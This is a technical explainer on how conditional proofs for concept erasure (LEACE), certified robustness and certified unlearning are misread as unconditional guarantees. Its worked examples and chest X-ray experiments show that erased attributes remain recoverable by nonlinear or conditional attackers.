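# When conditional optimality proofs are misread as safety guarantees for deployed AI: concept erasure, certified robustness and certified unlearning

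## What does a conditional guarantee promise?

Several methods for making machine-learning models safer or more private come with a mathematical proof. Concept erasure edits a model's internal data so that certain classifiers can no longer detect a chosen attribute in it, such as a person's gender. Certified robustness gives a distance within which no change to an input can alter the model's prediction. Certified unlearning removes the influence of a person's data from a trained model and bounds how far the result can differ from a model that never saw the data. Each proof establishes a conditional guarantee, a theorem of the form "if these assumptions hold, this property holds". Researchers prove the theorem once, but people who use the method have to check the assumptions for each system, usually by measurement.

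A hospital might want to help other hospitals train software to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, from chest X-rays without sharing the images. It could run the X-rays through a foundation model, a large network trained for general use, and share only the embeddings, the vectors of numbers by which the model represents each image. But embeddings carry more than the diagnosis. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which shows on the X-ray, so a recipient might work out from the embeddings which patients had undergone invasive treatment. To prevent this, the hospital could apply an eraser, a formula that edits every embedding before release. Nora Belrose and colleagues published the eraser in *LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form* (2023), where "closed form" means an explicit formula rather than a solution found by iterative search. *Erasing the Wrong Thing*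 (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with X-rays from a real hospital.

The theorem lets the hospital tell its patients something like "On the records from which we computed the eraser, no linear predictor beats a constant guess at tube status, if we score it with a convex loss." That guarantee covers only linear predictors, those records and convex losses, so it doesn't support the unconditional promise the hospital would like to make, "Nobody can learn from the shared data whether you had a chest tube."

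### The vocabulary

An embedding is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, 768 for the models that He and colleagues used. A linear classifier multiplies each entry by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. In two dimensions, this draws a straight line and labels everything on one side "tube" and everything on the other "no tube". If the tube patients formed a ring around the rest, no straight line would separate the groups, but a circle would. Classifiers that can draw curved boundaries, as most neural networks can, are nonlinear.

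To train a classifier, engineers choose a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse, and look for the weights that make its average smallest. A loss is convex if its graph is shaped like a bowl, so that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below it. Squared error is the standard example. If the right answer is 1, guesses of 0 and 2 each have a loss of 1, while their average has a loss of 0. Under any convex loss, the loss of the average guess is at most the average loss of the guesses. Convexity also means that a point with no lower values nearby is the lowest point overall. A deep network's loss is generally not convex as a function of its weights.

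A norm measures the length of a vector, so it can measure the size of a change to an input. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each entry. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives examples for images whose pixels run from 0 to 255. An ℓ2 change of 1.0, with the full brightness range as the unit, could alter one pixel by 255, a hundred pixels by 25 each, or a thousand pixels by 8 each. The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change to any single entry, so under that norm the first of these changes is about thirty times as large as the third.

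A threat model describes what an attacker knows and can do. In the hospital's case, He and colleagues assume that the attacker holds the erased embeddings and already knows the tube status of some patients. A participating hospital with records of its own patients would fit this description.

### From the model to the world

The clearest account of how a theorem reaches a real system comes from research on cyber-physical systems, machines such as self-driving cars in which software controls physical motion. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, distinguish an abstract guarantee Ĝ, which concerns a mathematical model and the data used at design time, from an operational guarantee G, which concerns the actual machine in its actual surroundings. The assumptions A connect them:

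$$\hat{G} \;\text{ and }\; A \;\Rightarrow\; G$$

A theorem establishes Ĝ, but the patients care about G, and the hospital needs A to get from one to the other. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which covers contracts that constrain AI agents, gives the example of a payment that is recorded as within budget even though the service charged further fees, because the proof covers only what is in the ledger.

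When an assumption fails, the theorem remains true and its conclusion may be true as well, but the theorem no longer gives us a reason to believe that conclusion. This happened in October 2026 in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. For decades researchers had proved results of the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, then this problem has no fast algorithm", where the hypothesis held that a certain logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponentially long to solve. OpenAI then refuted the hypothesis. As Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), this does not make the implications false, and many of those problems may still be hard. There is just one less argument that they are. Similarly, if a hospital's assumptions fail, tube status may or may not be readable, and somebody has to check.

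### Three families of method

Concept erasure edits embeddings or a model's weights. Engineers use it to try to stop a classifier from relying on gender or race, and interpretability researchers use it to see how a network's behaviour changes when a concept is removed. Data custodians such as the hospital want it for privacy. *LEACE* establishes linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor can predict the attribute better than a constant guess, under any convex loss.

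Certified robustness provides guarantees about individual predictions. An attacker can often make a classifier choose the wrong class by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Most early defences worked against the attacks their inventors had tried but failed against stronger ones. Anyone defending a classifier therefore has reason to want a proof that covers every attack up to a given size, including attacks not yet invented. Such a proof gives a certified radius, the distance from an input within which the predicted class cannot change. Randomized smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues, obtains this radius by taking a vote among the classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of the input.

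Certified unlearning updates a trained model after someone asks for their data to be deleted. Companies have trained image models on photographs that people uploaded to Flickr, and deleting a photograph from the server does not remove its influence on the model. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) also consider an operator who discovers that an attacker planted harmful examples in the training data. The guarantee limits how well anyone could distinguish the updated model from one trained without the deleted data.

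### Constraint and optimality

Papers in all three families tend to prove two things that readers easily confuse. They prove that a method satisfies a constraint, meaning that the property holds, and that the method is optimal, meaning that it is the best by some stated measure among the methods that satisfy the constraint.

The central theorem in *LEACE* has the form "minimise the change to the embedding, subject to zero covariance with the attribute". (Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together.) Only the constraint, zero covariance, protects a patient. Three older methods can also meet it with suitable settings. So can an eraser that replaces every embedding with the same fixed vector, which hides tube status completely but makes the data useless. The optimality result is that, among the edits that meet the constraint by multiplying the vector by a matrix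 and adding a constant, this one disturbs the embeddings least. That benefits the hospitals that receive the embeddings, but it means removing as little as the constraint allows, which gives the patient no extra protection.

The same distinction applies to certified robustness and certified unlearning. Cohen and colleagues prove that the prediction stays constant within a certain radius of the input, and then that nobody could certify a larger radius knowing only how often the classifier picks each class under noise. The second result doesn't show that their classifier is the most robust one available. In unlearning, Guo and colleagues note that retraining from scratch without the deleted data satisfies the constraint perfectly. The advantage of their own method is that it takes less computation.

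Neither half establishes whether the constraint is the property anyone needs. In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*, Lipton (2010) recalls a 1976 talk in which Gerry Popek described a large project to prove an operating system secure. Popek wrote a formula on the blackboard and said that if the function describing the system satisfied it, the system could not leak information. The team hoped to have a proof in two years. Lipton offered one on the spot, because every function satisfies that formula. The team's proof would therefore have been correct but shown nothing about the operating system.

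### Five kinds of assumption

The conditions of these theorems concern the data, the attacker, the model and its training, the computation, or how someone uses the result.

| Assumption about | Example | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| the data | New patients' X-rays resemble the records from which the hospital computed the eraser. | A linear classifier may again find a signal for tube status. |
| the attacker | The attacker changes an image by less than the certified radius in the ℓ2 norm. | A slight rotation can exceed the radius, though the picture looks the same. |
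| the model and its training | The model is linear, and its owner added a random term to the loss during training. | The deletion theorem does not apply, and the owner cannot add the term afterwards. |
| the computation | The computer works with exact real numbers. | Rounding errors can push a result past the limit in the proof. |
| the use | The hospital releases nothing else that bears on treatment. | A recipient can combine the embedding with the diagnosis. |

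Theorems differ in whether their assumptions mainly restrict the model or the attacker. Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about the network inside their smoothed classifier, so their method works on very large networks, but the guarantee covers only attacks that stay within a given ℓ2 distance of the input. Guo and colleagues place few limits on an attacker who inspects the finished model, but they require a linear model with a convex loss and inputs of bounded size.

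Authors do not always write such conditions down. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems. They sorted the assumptions under fourteen labels, many specific to physical machines (such as sensor noise and actuator limits), and found that authors rarely state their assumptions about neural networks explicitly. They did not cover security, so their survey is not evidence of how well authors describe attackers.

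### How a true theorem becomes a false claim

Cryptographers have argued about this for longer than machine-learning researchers have. Koblitz and Menezes, two mathematicians who have spent years criticising security proofs, write in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019) that "proof" in cryptography has a "conditional and contingent" meaning. They would still keep proofs, because proofs rule out whole categories of attack and let testers concentrate on the rest. But they ask researchers to describe the system, define the adversary, state the assumptions, give the proof, and then tell practitioners exactly what the theorem supports. This last step can go wrong in three ways, even when the mathematics is flawless.

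Somebody may drop a condition when restating a guarantee. For example, shortening "perfect linear erasure" to "perfect erasure" extends the claim from linear classifiers to every possible classifier. Nonlinear classifiers are easy to build, and He and colleagues found that they do recover tube status. The shorter phrase is also more likely to appear in a press release or a consent form.

Someone may also mistake the guaranteed property for a similar one. A robustness certificate establishes that the prediction will not change within the radius, but a reader may take it to mean that the prediction is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a wrong prediction can also be certified, as can a prediction on an image that an attacker has already altered. They imagine a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. In the hospital, such a classifier might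 answer "no pneumothorax" to every X-ray, and every answer would be certified even though it missed every patient with a collapsed lung.

The remaining error is to apply a result from one sample or setting to another. Koblitz and Menezes describe a case from Bluetooth, the short-range wireless standard. When two devices pair, they exchange points on a curve, each with an x- and a y-coordinate, and display a six-digit number for the owner to compare. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this procedure was secure, but his proof covered a version in which the number depended on the whole point, whereas the real protocol used only the x-coordinate. Nine years later Biham and Neumann altered the y-coordinates in transit, which did not affect the displayed numbers. With a probability of 25 per cent, both devices then settled on a key that the attacker knew.

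A guarantee about very large inputs can also be useless at practical sizes. The algorithm with which OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis beats exhaustive search as inputs grow without limit. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the version attaining the main bound remains an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer can store an input that large, so the theorem does not provide a faster solver in practice.

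Linear guardedness holds by construction on the records the hospital used to compute the eraser, but the hospital may be tempted to assume that it also holds for next year's patients. If the hospital checks its work by training a linear classifier with an ordinary loss to find chest tubes in the records used to compute the eraser, the classifier will do no better than chance, even if the eraser works badly on everybody else.

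## What does closed-form concept erasure prove?

LEACE makes the average embedding of patients with a chest tube equal to that of patients without one. When those averages are equal, no linear predictor of tube status can do better than a constant guess under a convex loss, which is why the hospital's check comes out at chance.

### Guardedness is a condition on averages

Let X be the embedding of a randomly chosen record and Z its attribute. A linear predictor has the form η(x) = c + Vx, where V holds the weights and c is a constant. With V = 0 it ignores the embedding and guesses the same for everyone. X linearly guards Z if, for every convex loss, no choice of c and V has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to each of the following conditions:

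- Every class has the same mean embedding, so that E[X | Z = z] = E[X] for every z.
- Every entry of the embedding has zero covariance with the attribute.
- Every linear predictor has the same average output in every class, a property the paper calls statistical parity.

The step from equal means to guardedness takes one line and uses Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. Take any linear predictor and split its expected loss by class:

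$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\eta(X),Z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathcal{L}(c+V\,\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z],\,Z)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathcal{L}(c+V\,\mathbb{E}[X],\,Z)\big]$$

The inequality is Jensen's, applied within each class. Replacing each patient's embedding with the average for that patient's class cannot raise the loss. The equality holds because the classes have the same average. The prediction on the right, c + V E[X], is the same for every patient, so the original predictor does no better than a constant guess.

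The converse also holds. If the class means differ, a predictor with a small weight along the difference has a lower cross-entropy (the usual loss for training classifiers) than any constant predictor. The covariance condition is equivalent to equal class means, because the covariance between an entry and membership of a class equals the probability of the class times the gap between the entry's class mean and its overall mean.

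When two groups have equal averages, a linear rule can still tell them apart better than a constant guess. Suppose an embedding is a single number, three patients without a tube have the values −1, −1 and 2, and three patients with one have 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, so linear guardedness holds. Yet the rule "tube if the number is positive" is right about four of the six patients, while a constant guess is right about three. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because counting mistakes is not a convex loss. The rule also flags two of the three tube patients but only one of the three others, so "statistical parity" here means equal average scores, not the equal shares of flagged patients that the term often refers to in work on fairness. Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, would not produce this rule, because training it on these six patients gives a constant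 prediction.

### The formula

An affine edit multiplies the embedding by a matrix and adds a constant, r(x) = Px + b. The edit changes the covariance matrix between the embedding and the attribute from Σ_XZ to PΣ_XZ, so the edited embedding guards the attribute exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0. This means P must map to zero every direction in which the embedding covaries with the attribute. An attribute with two values has only one such direction, along the line through the two class means.

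Many matrices do this. Belrose and colleagues look for the one with the smallest mean squared change, E‖r(X) − X‖², and find

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,Q\,W\,\big(x-\mathbb{E}[X]\big)$$

Here W is the inverse square root of the embedding's own covariance matrix Σ_XX, Q is the orthogonal projection onto the directions WΣ_XZ, and W⁺ undoes W. (If some direction has no variance, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse.) The calculation has three steps:

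1. Whiten. Subtract the mean and multiply by W, which stretches and squeezes the cloud of points until its variance is the same in every direction and its entries no longer correlate.
2. Project. In the whitened space, find the part of the vector that lies along the directions associated with the attribute.
3. Unwhiten. Convert that part back to the original scale and subtract it from the original embedding.

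When the attribute has two values, the formula amounts to predicting the attribute from the embedding by ordinary least squares, then moving the embedding parallel to the line between the class means, in proportion to the prediction. An engineer can compute the necessary means and covariances in one pass through the data.

### A worked example

Take embeddings with two entries and two equally common classes, with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Let the covariance matrix of all the data together be

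$$\Sigma_{XX}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The overall mean is zero, and only the first entry's average differs between the classes. The obvious way to remove this difference is to set the first entry to zero, sending (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂). This orthogonal projection makes the class means equal, and its mean squared change is 2, the variance of x₁.

LEACE takes the correlation between the entries into account. Whitening moves the class means to about ±(0.79, −0.21), so the direction to remove is no longer parallel to an axis. Projecting and unwhitening then give

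$$r(x_1,x_2)=\left(\tfrac{x_2}{2},\;x_2\right)$$

Both classes average zero in x₂, so both now have mean (0, 0), and the constraint holds. The first entry changes by x₁ − x₂/2, whose variance is 2 − 1 + ½ = 1.5. The second entry doesn't change. The mean squared change is therefore 1.5, a quarter less than for the orthogonal projection.

LEACE replaces x₁ with the best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂. Since x₂ has no linear relation to the class, the prediction has none either.

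### Why the best projection is oblique

The constraint PΣ_XZ = 0 fixes the direction that the edit removes, but not the line on which the points land. Earlier researchers had assumed that an eraser should project orthogonally, because the nearest point on a line is the one reached at a right angle. That is correct for a single point and a given line, but here the line can also be chosen. In the example, orthogonal projection moves every point onto the vertical axis, whereas LEACE moves them horizontally onto the line x₁ = x₂/2, which is closer to the data as a whole. LEACE can still move individual points farther than orthogonal projection does. For example, it moves (0, 2), which is already on the vertical axis, to (1, 2).

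The example also shows why the optimum doesn't depend on how we measure distance, within limits. Every linear edit that meets the constraint sends (x₁, x₂) to (αx₂, βx₂) for some α and β. Because x₁ − x₂/2 has zero covariance with x₂, the mean squared change splits into two parts:

$$1.5+2\left[(\alpha-\tfrac12)^2+(\beta-1)^2\right]$$

The first part is unavoidable, and the second is zero at α = ½ and β = 1, which gives LEACE. Counting changes to one entry ten times as heavily as changes to the other would change the size of the two parts, but the second would still be zero at the same α and β. Belrose and colleagues prove this in any number of dimensions for every norm induced by an inner product, meaning one whose square is a weighted sum of squares along some set of perpendicular axes. This includes the ℓ2 norm but not the ℓ∞ norm, so the theorem does not cover edits measured in ℓ∞.

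When the entries of an embedding already have mean zero, equal variance and no correlation, whitening does nothing and the best projection is orthogonal. Engineers can steer a generative model by adding or subtracting a concept's direction inside it while it runs. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that steering to delete a concept is equivalent to LEACE when the data are standardised in this way.

The claim that LEACE makes the smallest edit doesn't cover methods that use the attribute of the person each embedding belongs to. Someone who knows that attribute can make a smaller edit by subtracting from each embedding whatever a regression on the attribute predicts. In the example, this shifts one class left by 1 and the other right by 1, for a mean squared change of 1. Belrose and colleagues also derive this variant, but it requires a label for every record to be edited.

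The smallest edit that meets the constraint can still be large. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) applies LEACE with an entire second embedding as the concept to erase. In one constructed case, the two embeddings covary in every available direction, though only weakly in some. The only linear edit that meets the constraint then replaces the entire first embedding with zero, so that edit is optimal.

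### What the theorem assumes

Some of the theorem's assumptions ensure that the formula exists and gives the smallest edit. Others matter only to the person relying on the guarantee, and the calculation will not reveal whether they are violated.

| Assumption | Needed for the formula? | Needed for the guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite second moments | Yes. Otherwise the covariances do not exist. | Only finite means. |
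| Known population means and covariances | No. It runs on estimates. | Yes, for anyone outside the records used to compute the eraser. |
| Correct labels | No. It runs on any labels. | Yes. |
| An affine edit | Yes. The edit is the smallest of this type only. | No. Any edit that equalises the class means will do. |
| Linear readers | No. | Yes. |
| Convex loss | No. | Yes. |

Only errors in the estimate of Σ_XZ expose the patient, because they tilt the flattened direction away from the true line between the class means. A wrong estimate of the overall mean shifts every output by the same constant, which reveals nothing. A wrong estimate of Σ_XX makes the edit larger than it needs to be, but the edit still flattens the right direction.

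He and colleagues estimate how much signal such an error leaves. For embeddings with d entries and an eraser computed from n records, of which a fraction p have the attribute, the squared distance between the class means that remains in the wider population is roughly

$$\frac{d-1}{n\,p(1-p)}$$

in whitened units, provided that the original signal was strong. Take 768 entries and 10,000 records, half of them with tubes. If the embeddings are normally distributed within each class, a linear score pointing exactly along the leftover difference would have an AUROC of about 0.65. (AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random tube patient above a random patient without a tube, and 0.5 is guessing.) With a million records it would be about 0.52. If only 7 per cent of the 10,000 patients had tubes, roughly the share in the hospital data that He and colleagues used, it would be 0.78. These figures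 are upper references, because a real attacker has to estimate the leftover direction from limited data. Still, they show that the size of the fitting sample, and the number of positive cases in it, belong in any statement of the guarantee.

Random label errors do less harm than systematic ones. Suppose a clerk mislabels some records at a rate that depends only on whether there was a tube. The estimated covariance with the attribute shrinks but keeps its direction, so with enough data LEACE still removes the right direction. But if annotators miss the tubes that are hard to see, the labels describe "visible tube", and LEACE erases that attribute instead.

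The guarantee's most consequential restriction is that it covers only linear predictors, since neural networks can often recover an attribute that LEACE has erased. For an attribute measured as a number, such as age, it covers squared error but not every convex loss. It also applies only to the direct output of the edit, so a later nonlinear step, such as scaling every vector to length one, can make the class means differ again.

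### Earlier linear erasers

LEACE followed several other methods for hiding a concept from linear classifiers. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to find the concept, projects out the directions in the embeddings that the classifier uses, and repeats until new classifiers fail to find it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes RLACE as a minimax game in which one side chooses a projection and the other chooses the best linear classifier against it. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) orthogonally projects away the directions in which the embedding covaries with the concept, as in the example that deleted x₁.

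INLP can remove more dimensions than necessary. In one test on BERT, an early language model, Belrose and colleagues tried to erase 18 part-of-speech categories, such as noun and verb. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier still did better than always naming the most common category. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. SAL also achieves linear guardedness if it removes every covarying direction. Its inventors had not proved this, and the proof came later with the LEACE theorem.

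The advantage of the smaller edit over SAL depends on how the erased embeddings are used. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that if someone trains a new linear classifier on them, with a strictly convex loss and no penalty on large weights, all projections that map the same directions to zero lead to identical predictions. The worked example makes this plausible. One eraser outputs (0, x₂) and the other (x₂/2, x₂), but both outputs contain only x₂, so a new classifier can make the same predictions from either.

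The difference matters when the model that uses the embeddings is not retrained, because its weights were fitted to the original geometry. Holstege and colleagues tested this by erasing gender stereotypes about professions from the last layer of Meta's language model Llama 2 7B without retraining it. LEACE and SAL both removed most of the model's reliance on the stereotypes, but they also weakened its use of factual gender, as in "waitress". Before erasure, a one-unit rise in a profession's factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. After LEACE the factor was 12.1, and after SAL it was 5.9. The smaller drop under LEACE supports the preference for small edits, though squared distance is only a stand-in for usefulness. Holstege and colleagues' own method, SPLICE, makes a larger edit to preserve the covariance with a chosen task label, and it raised the factor from 15.7 to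 24.3.

LEACE has since become a component of other tools. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) uses it to measure how much two concepts overlap inside a network. The method erases one concept and records how much harder the other becomes to predict.

### The biography experiment

Belrose and colleagues first tested LEACE for fairness on short biographies labelled with each person's gender and profession. They embedded each biography with BERT, erased gender from the embeddings, and trained a logistic regression classifier to predict gender from the edited embeddings. After LEACE, the classifier did no better than always guessing the more common gender. RLACE did almost as well with an edit of similar size, but took about a hundred times as long.

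A classifier that predicts professions was 79.3 per cent accurate on the original embeddings and 77.3 per cent accurate on the erased ones. The measure of bias was the true-positive-rate gap, which for nurses is the share of female nurses whom the classifier recognises as nurses minus the same share for male nurses. The root mean square of this gap over all professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure. Refitting the classifier on the erased embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent, but it also raised the gap to 0.158.

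The erasure had worked correctly. Both classifiers are linear and use the same erased embeddings, so the theorem applies equally to both, and it is compatible with a gap of 0.084, 0.158 or some other value. The 0.084 gap was specific to one set of weights. An employer who erased gender, measured the gap once and then retrained the classifier could not assume that the gap had stayed the same.

The theorem allows this because it equalises the average scores of women and men across all biographies, whereas the true-positive-rate gap compares women and men within a profession. These aims conflict when profession and gender are associated. Suppose that half the women in a dataset and a tenth of the men are nurses, and that a linear "nurse" score averages one point higher for nurses than for everyone else, whatever their gender. Without erasure, women would average 0.4 points more than men. Guardedness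 requires equal overall averages, so within each profession men must average 0.4 points more than women. He and colleagues prove more generally that if the two labels are associated, no linear score on guarded embeddings can both be informative about the task and have equal averages for both groups within every task class.

This mechanism would make the classifier recognise male nurses more readily than female ones, the reverse of the usual stereotype. It is unclear whether this accounts for the 0.158. A root mean square discards the sign, so the figure could reflect the old bias returning, an overcorrection, or a mix of the two across professions. Choosing a less disruptive eraser would not have helped much. The result of Holstege and colleagues implies that if SAL had done the erasing, a refit without a penalty on large weights would have produced the same predictions, and hence the same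 gap.

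## Why can a concept still be read after perfect linear erasure?

On the records the hospital used to compute the eraser, LEACE gives patients with and without a chest tube the same average embedding. An attacker may still be able to tell the two groups apart. Their embeddings may be distributed differently around that average, a later classifier may make the averages differ again, and the averages may still differ among patients who share a diagnosis. The averages are also only estimates, so they may not be equal for other patients.

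### Readers that can draw curves

Suppose an embedding has two entries, each either 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. Patients at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have a tube, and the rest do not. The product of the two entries is then 1 for patients with a tube and −1 for patients without one.

Both groups average (0, 0), so neither entry has any covariance with tube status. LEACE therefore has no direction to remove and returns every embedding unchanged. Linear guardedness holds, but anyone can determine every patient's tube status by multiplying the two entries.

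A neural network with two hidden units can do the equivalent. One unit computes x₁ + x₂ and replaces negative results with zero, and the other does the same for −x₁ − x₂. Their outputs sum to 2 for every tube patient and 0 for everyone else.

Real embeddings have plenty of structure of this kind. He and colleagues tested LEACE on CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, labelled for 40 attributes such as smiling or wearing lipstick. They embedded the photographs with four general-purpose vision models. For each of 85 pairs of attributes, they treated one as the permitted task and erased the other. Linear classifiers trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 in every case. On photographs of other people, linear classifiers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the vision model. A neural network with two hidden layers averaged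 between 0.863 and 0.903. The network used one fixed configuration throughout, so an attacker who tuned it might do better.

### Classifiers trained on the erased embeddings

Many people who receive embeddings use them only to train a classifier, then work with the labels it produces. If no linear classifier can predict gender from the embeddings, it seems natural to expect that the labels of a linear profession classifier won't reveal gender either.

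Earlier papers, including some by Ravfogel and Goldberg, had relied on this inference. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) found that it holds for classifiers with two labels, under certain restrictions. Their theorem covers linear rules that output only which side of a boundary a point falls on, with a fixed level of confidence. Applying one such rule to the output of another gives a rule of the same type. So if no rule of this type can detect gender in the embeddings, none can detect it in a two-valued label that such a rule produced.

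A related result bounds how much gender information can leak into a linear classifier's labels. Suppose that half the people in the data are women, and that no linear classifier guesses gender correctly more than 50 per cent + ε of the time. Then any linear classifier with two labels, such as "nurse" and "not nurse", gives the first label to women and men at rates that differ by at most 2ε. If ε is one percentage point, the rates differ by at most two percentage points.

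LEACE does not guarantee either condition, because linear guardedness does not limit yes-or-no decisions. The rule "x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1" is right about tube status for three of the four points. That makes ε 25 percentage points, so the bound permits a difference of 50 percentage points. The rule reaches that limit because it flags half the tube patients and none of the others.

With more labels, the attribute can come back completely. A softmax classifier computes one linear score per class, converts the scores into probabilities and picks the most probable class. Ravfogel and colleagues consider one with four classes, whose scores use the weights

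$$\alpha(1,1),\quad \alpha(-1,1),\quad \alpha(-1,-1),\quad \alpha(1,-1)$$

For a patient at (1, 1) the scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0. As α grows, the probability of the first class approaches 1. For each of the other points, the probability of its own class also approaches 1. The label then shows which quadrant the patient is in, and a second classifier only has to learn which two quadrants contain tube patients.

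The earlier argument fails because choosing the largest of several scores is not a linear operation, even though each score is a linear function of the embedding. Belrose and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the LEACE paper that a classifier stacked on top of a softmax classifier is no longer a linear setup. Their theorem still holds, but anyone who planned to publish the labels gets less protection from it than they may have expected. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove more generally that if flat boundaries cut the space into K regions, and everyone within a region has the same attribute value, then some softmax classifier with K classes recovers the attribute.

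They tried this on the same collection of biographies that Belrose and colleagues used. After erasing gender from BERT embeddings with RLACE, they trained classifiers with 2 to 64 labels so that the predicted labels would contain as much information about gender as possible. With four to eight labels, a second classifier could recover gender almost perfectly from those predictions alone.

The researchers trained the classifier in that experiment to leak, so its labels had nothing to do with professions. In their two-label tests, they also trained ordinary profession classifiers, which leaked much less than the adversarial ones. The experiment therefore shows what a recipient could do on purpose. How much an ordinary classifier with many professions leaks by accident has to be measured separately, case by case.

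### What the diagnosis gives away

The hospital wants other hospitals to learn about pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), which often occurs in patients with chest tubes. In the data that He and colleagues used, 88 per cent of images with a tube also showed pneumothorax, compared with 11 per cent of images without a tube. Someone who knew only the diagnosis could rank images by the likelihood of a tube with an AUROC of 0.886. He and colleagues call this imputation. An eraser cannot prevent it as long as recipients learn the diagnosis.

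The hospital can try to prevent conditional leakage, which is whatever the embedding reveals about tubes beyond what the diagnosis already reveals. Measuring it requires comparing patients who have the same diagnosis. LEACE instead pools all diagnoses and equalises the average embeddings of patients with and without tubes. When diagnosis and tube status are associated, this aim conflicts with the one the hospital should have.

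The same conflict arises between gender and profession, where equal overall averages force a "nurse" score to differ between women and men in the same profession. Here, 88 per cent of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without, a difference of 77 points. Guardedness requires a linear pneumothorax score to have the same overall average in both groups. If the score also separates the diagnoses equally well with and without a tube, tube patients must average lower than other patients with the same diagnosis, by 0.77 times the gap between diagnoses. Only a score with the same average for both diagnoses avoids this difference, and such a score is useless to a linear reader. LEACE therefore hides the tube in the population as a whole by leaving a trace of it among patients with the same diagnosis.

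Choosing another global eraser does not help. The method of Holstege and colleagues preserves the covariance with a task label and therefore keeps the linear task signal, so it has to leave such a trace whenever the task is associated with the attribute. Erasure can also fail without that association. LEACE removes one direction for a two-valued attribute, which is not enough if the tube shows up along different directions in the two diagnosis groups.

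### The chest-tube experiment

He and colleagues worked with 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, on which experts had outlined collapsed lungs and chest tubes. They embedded the images with three models that, according to their documentation, had not been trained on this dataset. They divided the patients into five groups and held out each group in turn for testing. The hospital fitted the eraser on data from four fifths of the remaining patients. The attacker had data from the other fifth and knew which of them had chest tubes.

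The attacker trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on erased embeddings and kept whichever did better on validation data. One version of the attacker used only the embeddings. Another also used the diagnosis, and the researchers scored it only on pairs of patients with the same diagnosis. They call this score the conditional AUROC. The results below are for RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. TC-LEACE is the researchers' modification of LEACE.

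| AUROC for | Raw embeddings | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, an attacker shown two patients with the same diagnosis, one with a tube and one without, would rank them correctly about 77 per cent of the time, which is a conditional AUROC of about 0.77. With the two other models, the conditional AUROC was 0.671 and 0.648. The researchers estimated the noise in this test by shuffling tube labels within each diagnosis, and set the threshold for a detectable leak at 0.578.

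The erasure also lowered the AUROC of a linear pneumothorax classifier by 0.176. As the algebra predicts, the loss was greatest for patients treated with a tube. On the raw embeddings, the classifier recognised collapsed lungs more easily in patients with a tube (0.949) than in those without (0.886), probably because it used the tube as a clue. After LEACE, the figures were 0.614 and 0.808, so treated patients had become harder to classify. A neural network lost only 0.021. Linear erasure therefore mostly harms linear classifiers, which are also the only classifiers it prevents from detecting the erased concept.

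### Why the usual audits passed

A hospital might run two checks before releasing the embeddings, and this release would pass both.

A linear classifier trained to find tubes in the fitting data scored exactly 0.5 in every fold and for every model, as it had to. If someone had shuffled the tube labels before the eraser was fitted, a check with the same shuffled labels would still have given 0.5, even though the eraser would have removed the wrong thing.

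The hospital could also compare the attack's score with the 0.886 obtained from the diagnosis alone. A higher score would prove that the embeddings leak something beyond the diagnosis. The attack on the embeddings reached 0.804, which doesn't show whether there is such a leak.

This happens because AUROC averages over all pairs of one image with a tube and one without. In about 78 per cent of pairs, the tube image shows a collapsed lung and the other does not, so the diagnosis alone ranks them correctly. Only about 20 per cent of pairs share a diagnosis. LEACE makes the embedding less useful for ranking the first group, which pulls the overall AUROC below 0.886. The attacker can still rank the second group well, where the diagnosis is no help, without changing the overall AUROC much.

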